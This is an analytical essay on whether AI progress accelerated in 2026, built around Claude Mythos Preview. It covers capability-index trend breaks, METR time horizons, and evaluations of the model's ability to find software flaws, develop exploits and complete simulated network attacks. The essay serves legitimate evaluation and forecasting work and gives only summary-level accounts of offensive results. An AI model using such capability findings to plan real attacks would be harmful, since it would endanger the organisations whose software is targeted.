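Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected organizations. Epoch AI's table has no score for it, so the main evidence about its general capability comes from Anthropic's own variant of the index. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, this variant covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few benchmarks connect the internal and public results, so the variant's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic's models do unusually well on Anthropic's own tests.

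Anthropic gave the comparison in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the report on that model's tests. A line through eight earlier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5.1 months ahead

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the same line, or less than a month ahead of it. Anthropic described this as within the error bars of the historical trend.

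Chance could explain the 5.8-point gap if earlier Claude models scatter widely enough around their trend line. With eight evenly spaced models, a 95% prediction interval extends about three times the scatter above and below the line, so Mythos Preview is outside it if the scatter is less than 1.9 points. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude models scatter by about 1.3 points around their own line. If the scatter on Anthropic's variant is similar, the interval extends about 4 points each way, and Mythos Preview is well above it.

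Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos jumped because it is a larger model than Opus or Sonnet, so it should benefit from its size as well as from the passage of time. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation because it belongs to the older, smaller class and stayed near the earlier trend line. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models gave no significant help. It withheld the details, so the public cannot check these claims.

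### Where to place the break

A model can be ahead of the trend without changing its slope. To estimate how much faster progress had become, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview compared the slopes before and after a break, and tried two places for it:

| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 times |
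| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 times |

Both rows show the same jump of 5.8 points above the trend. It adds about 16 points a year to the slope if spread over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, and about 35 if spread over the two months since Opus 4.6. The later break also makes the slope very sensitive to noise, since a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes it by about 6 points a year.

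If the trend line is allowed to bend at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after the bend. The line can then pass exactly through any score Mythos Preview might have received, so a perfect fit is no evidence of acceleration. Moving the bend to Opus 4.5 leaves two models after it, which is hardly better.

Analysts usually pick a break because something unusual seems to have happened there, so they need a stricter test than they would for a break chosen before looking at the data. They can simulate thousands of straight-line trends with the real release dates and the usual scatter, find the break that most improves the fit in each, and accept the real break only if it improves the fit by more than 95% of the simulated breaks do. They should also require several models on each side of a break.

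A simpler safeguard is to confirm the break with new data. Someone who proposed in April 2026 that Claude models would improve faster from Mythos Preview onwards could test this using only later models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes using the index to detect rapid accelerations. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the paper considers only a single break, whereas real acceleration may be more gradual. In that case, no break date is correct, and the estimated date mostly reflects where the data bend most.

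### One company's models or everyone's

The writer Ramez Naam objected that Anthropic had compared Mythos Preview only with other Claude models. According to Mowshowitz, Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and found that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. The jump departed from Anthropic's own trend, but it did not make the best score from any company rise faster.

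Naam's conversion is hard to verify, but later public scores show the same pattern. Nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, each set a new best for Anthropic in Epoch AI's September table. A line through their scores rises by 14.0 points a year, close to the 13.6 on Anthropic's variant. The next table compares four later models with that line and with Epoch AI's line through the records of all companies.

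| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Distance from Claude line | Distance from line for all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 155.9 | +0.1 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 157.7 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | +4.6 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.6 | +2.0 | −2.1 |

Fable 5 was about four months ahead of Anthropic's trend but only about two weeks ahead of the industry's. Its score was just above 161.7, the upper limit of the 95% prediction interval for Claude models. That result is borderline, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

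Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether Naam's analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz considers the comparison meaningful but prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. Those models did worse on the ECI than their general ability would suggest, and Mythos Preview probably shares their weaknesses. If it caught up anyway, its underlying improvement was large, and people should expect more from the next Claude models.

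This reply is reasonable for forecasting Anthropic's models, but it assumes that the weaknesses did not change. Anthropic may have fixed them, which would raise the score without an equally large gain elsewhere. Naam's comparison is the right one for judging how quickly the world's most capable AI is improving, and by that standard the evidence for a break in spring 2026 is weak.

### Acceleration over longer periods

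The evidence for an earlier acceleration is much stronger, because many models came before and after it. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and 15 points per year afterwards. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI warns that its ECI estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more strictly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, predicted the scores of later models, and repeated this with one more observation each time. It mainly compared how well each curve predicted the next six months, which penalizes a curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly.

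Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's limits on tools and attempts may suit recent training methods less well, but there was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

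The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Their agreement therefore does not show that AI improved faster at everything. They also include many of the same models, so they are not independent confirmations.

In the September 2026 update, the two lines rise by 14 and 6 points a year. On the day the first reasoning models appeared, the lines are 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The 2024 acceleration therefore seems to have included both a jump in scores and a change in slope. The jump may also explain why the earlier analysis put the break in April, five months before those models appeared. That analysis used a line that could bend but not jump, so the line had to steepen early to reach the higher scores.

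Since then, the frontier has advanced at a nearly constant pace. The best ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Rates calculated from two models are rough, but all 13 record scores are within about two points of a straight line.

METR's time horizons give a less settled picture. In January 2026, METR published a doubling time for each of three periods, and the growth per year follows from it:

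| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | A 5-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 197 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

Choosing a starting year is much like choosing a break. The shorter periods suggest acceleration, but they contain fewer models, so a few unusual models affect the result more. The periods also overlap, so the three figures are not separate measurements. METR has since corrected its calculation and added models. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, gives 129 days for the period since 2023, using data up to April 2026. That estimate has barely changed, but METR's current tasks are too short to measure newer models reliably.

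A December 2025 reanalysis of METR's task results up to GPT-5.2 shows that they are a poor basis for predicting future ability. It compared four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, two curves that become steeper and one that levels off. All four fitted the results almost equally well, with the same average error in their predicted chances of success. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches tasks that take a human a month, while the other three eventually do. Adding METR's older data did not help distinguish between the shapes, although a single smooth curve did not fit a visible bend in the earlier part of the series well.

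These results are compatible with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI found good evidence against a single straight line from 2023 onwards, but several accelerating curves predicted well, so it could not determine an exact growth rate. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that progress sped up in 2024 without knowing which curve to extend into 2027.

*METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was temporary. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years and then went back to the old seven-month rate, they would remain about ten times longer than if the rate had never changed.

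### What models after Mythos Preview can settle

When Mythos Preview appeared, its score was equally consistent with an outlier, a level shift (a one-time step) or a change of slope. Each would imply different scores for later models of the same class, shown here as points above the old trend line. The last column uses Anthropic's slope of 28.8 points a year.

| Time after Mythos Preview | Outlier | One-time step | New slope |
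|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 months | 0 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| 6 months | 0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| 12 months | 0 | 5.8 | 21.0 |

If each model has a scatter of 1.3 points, the difference between Mythos Preview and a single successor has a standard error of about 1.9. The predictions for a step and a new slope would differ by about two standard errors after three months and four after six. Opus 4.7 could not distinguish the two because it belongs to a smaller class and came only nine days later, when even a new slope would have added less than half a point.

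The public Claude scores up to July look most like a one-time jump for larger models. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed on the old trend line, while Fable 5 and Mythos Preview were above it by similar amounts. Opus 5 was 2.0 points above the line, which is within the prediction interval but high enough that faster growth can't be ruled out.

METR then obtained scores for unreleased models. It worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its report on November 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result that scores on Anthropic's variant of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone are still consistent with a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased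 models' scores rule it out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

This is considerably better evidence for a new slope than Anthropic had in April, because several models after Mythos Preview now support it. But if METR chose October 2025 as the break after seeing the scores, the confidence interval is too narrow. If the report dated unreleased models by the end of training and older ones by their release, a two-month gap between those dates would also inflate the recent models' lead over the old line by more than two points. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

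Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster.

Naam's objection applies here too. Globaia reports that adding other companies' models lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR considers 1.4 closer to the truth if Anthropic was simply behind its rivals in 2025, but too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic could also have sped up while the public frontier advanced at a steady pace, since the company may have been catching up and its newest models were not yet in Epoch AI's table.

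Even if the slope has changed, it may not stay at its new value. Globaia says METR's data fit either a single increase in speed or a loop in which better AI keeps accelerating AI research. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the single increase would bring two years' worth of progress in 2027, and the loop would bring four to five years' worth. Analysts will need data from more AI models to distinguish the two, because they have to measure a change in the slope itself.

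The newest public score is high but hard to compare with the trend because the scale has changed. Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, while Epoch AI's September line predicted about 168 for the middle of that month, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. On the old scale, Fable 5.2 would be at the top of the interval and about five months ahead. But GPT-4 scores 122 on Globaia's chart, compared with 126 in the September table. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 4 report on moving the index to a new statistical method, which may explain the change. An analyst would need to refit the line to the earlier models' revised scores before deciding whether Fable 5.2 departs from the trend.

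## Weighing the evidence together: Claude Mythos Preview and software vulnerabilities

Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the general capability trend for earlier Claude models, but it became famous for cybersecurity. The public evidence on its cybersecurity skills includes a dramatic announcement, a steep rise in recorded software flaws, and tests that seemed to contradict one another. No single piece of evidence is conclusive, so an analyst has to work out what each one can show before combining them.

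### The announcement, the alarm and the first replies

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and the same day launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could, when asked, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They had already found thousands that they believed were of high or critical severity. Over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details, and outsiders could check very little.

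These claims concern both vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development, which means turning a weakness into a working attack. A model can improve much more at one than at the other.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport describes the alarm that followed. Thomas Friedman, in a New York Times column, called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign" and predicted that any criminal or terrorist group could hack major infrastructure if such a tool became widely available. Newport argues that the abilities weren't new. Anthropic had already credited Claude Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 unknown flaws, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test where Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6%. Newport considers that solid but incremental progress.

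On April 16, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, could connect only one published flaw to Glasswing. This was weak evidence against Anthropic's claims, because Anthropic can wait up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details. Even if every claim were true, few flaws would have appeared within nine days.

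### The spike in serious vulnerabilities

The number of serious software flaws disclosed each month soon rose. Companies and researchers list publicly disclosed flaws in a shared system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and each listed flaw is called a CVE. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 notable organizations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 2.4 times its 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June count at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest month before the release.

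Chance cannot explain a rise of this size. If flaws appeared independently, a monthly count of 500 would typically vary by about 22, but June's count was about 1,000 higher. Companies often publish flaws in batches, which adds variation, but hardly enough to produce three such months in a row.

Measurement changes explain a little of the increase. Severity ratings and disclosure records change after publication, and Epoch AI (2026) later raised the pre-Mythos record from about 440 to about 490. If the June count stands, it is about three times the revised record.

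News coverage probably contributed by encouraging more people to look for flaws, and it may have persuaded some companies to publish flaws they would otherwise have fixed quietly. But publicity alone is less likely to produce a CVE than an entry in a news-based incident database, because a CVE requires somebody to find a flaw.

Exposure is the most serious rival explanation. Here it means the effort people put into searching:

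published flaws = search effort × flaws found per unit of effort × probability of publication

Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in model credits. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs over the OpenBSD operating system, which produced several dozen findings. The full $100 million would pay for 5,000 searches of that size. If the other two terms stayed constant, search effort in May would have needed to be 3.6 times its 2025 level to produce the whole spike, and higher still if the easiest flaws ran out first. Such an increase is plausible with that much new money.

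Nobody has published what the 21 organizations spent on searching before and after April, so an analyst cannot calculate flaws found per dollar. A control group of organizations without access to Mythos Preview could show how much the count rose because of other AI tools and general interest. But the organizations with access received the model and the credits together, so comparing the two groups would not separate the effect of a better model from that of a bigger budget.

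### Would earlier models have found the same flaws?

The best way to tell a news-driven spike from a real change in capability is to give an older model the same searches. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each run causes. Carlini and colleagues report that, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview caused 595.

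This comparison keeps the projects and the number of runs constant, and the older model found a little under half as much. If Mythos Preview found all of May's extra flaws and the same ratio applies to serious flaws in commercial software, Opus 4.6 would have produced an excess of roughly 110% to 120% instead of 262%, and the count would still have more than doubled. Both assumptions are generous, and crashes are only a rough guide to serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic also ran the test, and a model that works longer in each run searches more even when the number of runs is equal.

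In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort went further and tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight identified a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing system for finding vulnerabilities, but it published the full transcripts for others to check.

Fort gave the models the function containing this flaw, along with some background, and asked them to assess its security, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the right place in a large body of code. Fort acknowledges that these tests did not measure whether the models could find a flaw from start to finish.

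A model that labeled every piece of code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader raised this problem, Fort ran six of the models three times each on the repaired function. They raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. Three models reported a vulnerability in every run on both versions of the code, so their warnings could not be used to tell whether the flaw was present.

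AISLE's own record is better evidence that models before Mythos Preview could find important flaws with expert help. Its system, which combines various models with specialized software, had found 15 CVEs in the encryption library OpenSSL since mid-2025, some in code more than 25 years old. This record doesn't show how much earlier models would have found with Glasswing's budget and methods.

The most quoted evidence against a large jump comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, describes a scan of 178,000 lines of code. The scan reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes over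 the previous eight to ten months.

All the tools searched curl's code, but developers had already fixed the flaws the earlier tools found before the last one ran. Any tool that went last would have had fewer flaws left to find, and those would have been harder to find. A fairer test would run each model with the same budget on a copy of curl from before the first AI scan.

Later releases also changed the meaning of the curl result. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that curl's next update fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for a single release, after a community effort prompted by the Mythos finding. Stenberg's *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) lists nine more security fixes in the release after that and 22 planned for October 14, including a rare one of high severity. The code therefore still contained many flaws in May, at least one of them 25 years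 old. In June, Epoch AI had inferred that earlier AI tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have. But the later discoveries make it more likely that one scan is a poor measure of what a model can find. The count also depends heavily on how many people are searching. In July, curl accepted no vulnerability reports, so a monthly series would show a dip unrelated to the safety of the code or the ability of any model.

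A model can also be more useful without finding more flaws, if it raises fewer false alarms. A team that can check 100 reports a month will confirm 20 flaws if one report in five is right, and 80 if four in five are. Stenberg and the internet company Cloudflare both noted how few false alarms Mythos Preview raised. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Part of the spike could therefore come from better sorting of possible flaws, which is a real gain in capability but a different one from spotting flaws that earlier models missed.

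### Tests of exploit development

The evidence on exploit development is stronger because the tests give every model the same known flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two academic benchmarks that were hard enough to separate the best models. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome on 21 of 41 flaws. No other model achieved it with the same harness, although one did on two flaws with a private harness. If two models were equally good and only one of them succeeded on each of 21 flaws, the chance that the same model would succeed every time is about one in a million.

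The other benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. This gap is roughly tenfold, compared with roughly twofold in the crash test, which suggests that the model improved more at developing exploits than at finding flaws.

Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, though the ExploitBench researchers checked the results and transcripts. Both benchmarks use flaws that developers had already fixed, so the models might have seen useful material in training. Cheng and colleagues also tested 12 flaws in cryptocurrency programs that came to light after all the models' training data ended. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12, in simulation and with eight attempts at each. The sample is small, but having seen the answers in training cannot explain the result.

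Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a specialized version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. An error in the trend line would affect both estimates in the same way, so the overlap between their intervals does not show that the models were equal. The models differ more clearly on the harder benchmarks.

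The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. The network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company.

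AISI also estimates a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate. It estimated the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded these trends. AISI concluded that it was too early to tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could not measure the limit of its abilities.

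### Two versions of one model

Some analysts saw no jump. *How good is Mythos?*, published about a month after the announcement, pooled the cybersecurity results available at the time. It estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the range, and that GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead.

Much of the disagreement arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators, including AISI at first, had tested an early version saved during development. Glasswing participants received a stronger one in April. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, so the sceptics had described that version fairly accurately.

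| Assessment | Version of Mythos Preview | Result for Mythos Preview | Result for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's first report | Early | Finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Not included |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Mostly early | 0.75 months ahead of trend | 1.36 months ahead |
| AISI's later report | April | Finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Epoch AI's index | April | 7 months ahead of trend | 3 months ahead |

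The AISI results alone cannot prove that the April version was better. Two equally good models, given 10 attempts each, would differ by at least as much as 6 successes to 3 about 37% of the time. The April version was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, but a difference of 3 to 0 could be due to chance too. The main evidence for a difference comes from the larger benchmarks.

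The other cause was that several early benchmarks were nearly saturated. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats this small gap as its strongest evidence against a large jump. But Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, because its instructions do not make clear that a model must use one particular flaw, and a model can lose points for crashing the program through a different one. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only later.

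*How good is Mythos?* also raises two objections that the newer tests don't resolve. The trend line dates other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its limited release, and each month between its limited and general release would take a month off its lead. GPT-5.5 also cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token, so it might do better in a comparison with equal spending on each model.

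Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development. It considered the model's advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget uncertain, and thought it probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The evidence fits this mixed assessment better than it fits calling the model a breakthrough or dismissing it as hype.

### Evidence since June

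The number of recorded flaws remained high. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's threat researchers found that monthly CVEs of all severities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that the year's total passed 66,000 in September, the number an industry body had forecast for the whole year. Later in the year, Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reported that VulnCheck had counted over 100,000 flaws, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted research, but not specifically to Mythos Preview.

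So this was not a brief news spike, though it may still be temporary. VulnCheck (2026) says it is unclear whether the higher volumes will last or are a surge as people apply new models to existing code. If software contained 10,000 flaws that AI could find, and searchers found a fifth of the remaining ones each month, they would find 2,000 in the first month, 1,600 in the second and 1,280 in the third. The monthly count would fall as it does when attention fades, even though the models were as capable as before.

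Attacks are closer to harm than disclosures are. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by a factor of about 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.1 if the cases were independent. They probably aren't, because one group of attackers may exploit several flaws in a campaign. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's warning that attack campaigns and companies' disclosure schedules can easily move such small monthly counts.

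Disclosures grew as well, so it makes sense to measure attacks as a share of them. Google observed attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. If 2025 had fewer than 50,000 disclosures, as VulnCheck's totals suggest, the 127 flaws exploited that year were at least 0.25% of the total. This comparison is rough because it mixes two organizations' data, but VulnCheck also finds a steady share in its own data, about 1.4%. That share is higher than Google's, so one organization's figure for 2025 can't be compared with the other's for 2026. A steady share suggests that attacks grew roughly in line with the number of known flaws. Defenders still have more attacks to stop, but the data don't show that criminals gained Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits.

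Google's researchers also found that half of the flaws they could attribute to AI would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Research programmes often direct AI at the most sensitive software, and Google suspects that this accounts for much of the difference, so the higher share is not clear evidence of greater skill. Many AI discoveries are also missing from the data, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws without requesting a CVE.

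### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

An analyst with a dozen findings of different quality needs a way to combine them. Bayes' rule starts with the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if the claim is true / probability of the finding if the claim is false

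The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for this case. The claim is that a new model is at least three months ahead of the trend in exploit development. Suppose that one in ten such announcements proves correct, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The model then does far better than its predecessor on a hard benchmark. If this would happen 80% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 8. A second finding has probabilities of 60% and 15%, for a ratio of 4.

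If the findings are independent, the odds become 32 (8 × 4) to 9, a probability of about 78%. If the second finding only repeats the first, the odds remain 8 to 9, or about 47%. Most real cases are in between, and the right ratio for the second finding is the one that applies once the analyst knows the first. If that ratio is 2, the odds are 16 to 9, or 64%.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Newport cited Fort's experiment and a report from the head of Hugging Face as separate findings, but a reader pointed out that the second was quoting the first. ExploitGym is one of the benchmarks in the index, so giving full weight to both Epoch AI's estimate of 7 months and the ExploitGym result also counts ExploitGym twice.

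News volume has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a dramatic announcement from a leading AI company draws heavy coverage 90% of the time when it is true and 85% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.06. Heavy coverage then raises a 10% probability that the announcement is true to only about 10.5%. A hundred articles based on one announcement add little evidence beyond the announcement itself.

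The same method gives a different answer for discovery. Take the claim that the new model finds far more flaws than its predecessor on a fixed budget, again with prior odds of 1 to 9:

| Finding | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More crashes with the same number of runs | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A spike in serious CVEs | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| A modest result on heavily searched code | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |

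Multiplying the ratios gives 2.16, which raises the probability to about 19%. The spike looks like the most impressive of the three pieces of evidence, but it barely affects the result because a large rise in spending would probably have produced a spike anyway.

These results depend heavily on the prior. In the exploit example with two independent findings, prior odds of 1 to 99 would give 24% instead of 78%, and even odds would give 97%. The analyst should therefore publish the prior and the ratios with the answer, so that readers can substitute their own. Writing down the ratios before seeing the findings also makes it harder to adjust them to reach a preferred conclusion.

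### Reporting a provisional judgement

"Mythos is dangerous" and "Mythos is hype" both hide the differences between the skills involved. A useful report makes a separate claim about each skill, names the explanations that remain possible, and states what evidence could change the judgement. For Mythos Preview it could look like this:

| Subject | Provisional judgement | Explanations still open | Evidence to look for |
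|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | Probably a large gain over earlier models | Anthropic ran its own models on the main tests | A repeat by an independent evaluator |
| Discovery on a fixed budget | Some gain, of uncertain size | More spending and more people searching | Old and new models on the same code with equal budgets |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Able to complete attacks on small, undefended networks | Few attempts, and chance differences between versions | AISI's planned tests with active defences |
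| Attacks by criminals | More exploited flaws in 2026 | More disclosures to exploit, and a few large campaigns | Counts for the full year, divided by disclosures |

The report also needs to set a date for the next check in advance, so that a provisional judgement doesn't become permanent because nobody returns to it, and so that the analyst can't wait for a convenient month. The end of January 2027 would suit the last row, since the full-year counts would be available and late entries for December would have had a month to arrive. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks down CVE counts by severity and by the organization that reported them, so the analyst could also compare organizations with and without early access to Mythos Preview.

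### When to act before the evidence is complete

Sometimes the decision cannot wait for the next check. A simple rule is to act when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

probability that the danger is real × loss prevented > cost of acting

Suppose a short delay to a release would cause a loss of 5 units and prevent a loss of 100 if the danger is real. The delay is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so the 10% prior would justify it before anyone ran a test. A measure that caused a loss of 60 units to prevent the same loss of 100 would need a probability above 60%. The two findings in the exploit example would justify that measure if they were independent (78%) but not if one repeated the other (47%).

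Withholding a model from defenders as a precaution can also cause harm. Stenberg argues that projects that do not use AI to check their code give attackers more time to find flaws first. Glasswing reduced this harm by giving many defenders early access, but their advantage was temporary. In later tests, AISI found that an open-weight model trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. If Mythos Preview's skills spread at the same pace, defenders' head start would have ended between August and November 2026.

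OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company declared Astra its first model at that level on September 1. Two days later, it began a limited release and restricted the full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

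"Cannot rule out" is a claim about the limits of the evidence, while the September declaration was a claim about what the model could do. The first is compatible with a probability of 10% or 80%, and it can justify precautions at either if the possible loss is large enough. A chart of OpenAI's risk levels would show a jump on September 1, but the change in the company's judgement doesn't show that Astra became more capable during those 25 days.

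Precaution also makes the longer series hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity as a precaution. The seven months between High and Critical are therefore a poor measure of how fast the models improved, because OpenAI was unsure at the first date and had reached a conclusion by the second. An analyst who uses such a series should record for each date whether the company had found the ability or had only failed to rule it out.
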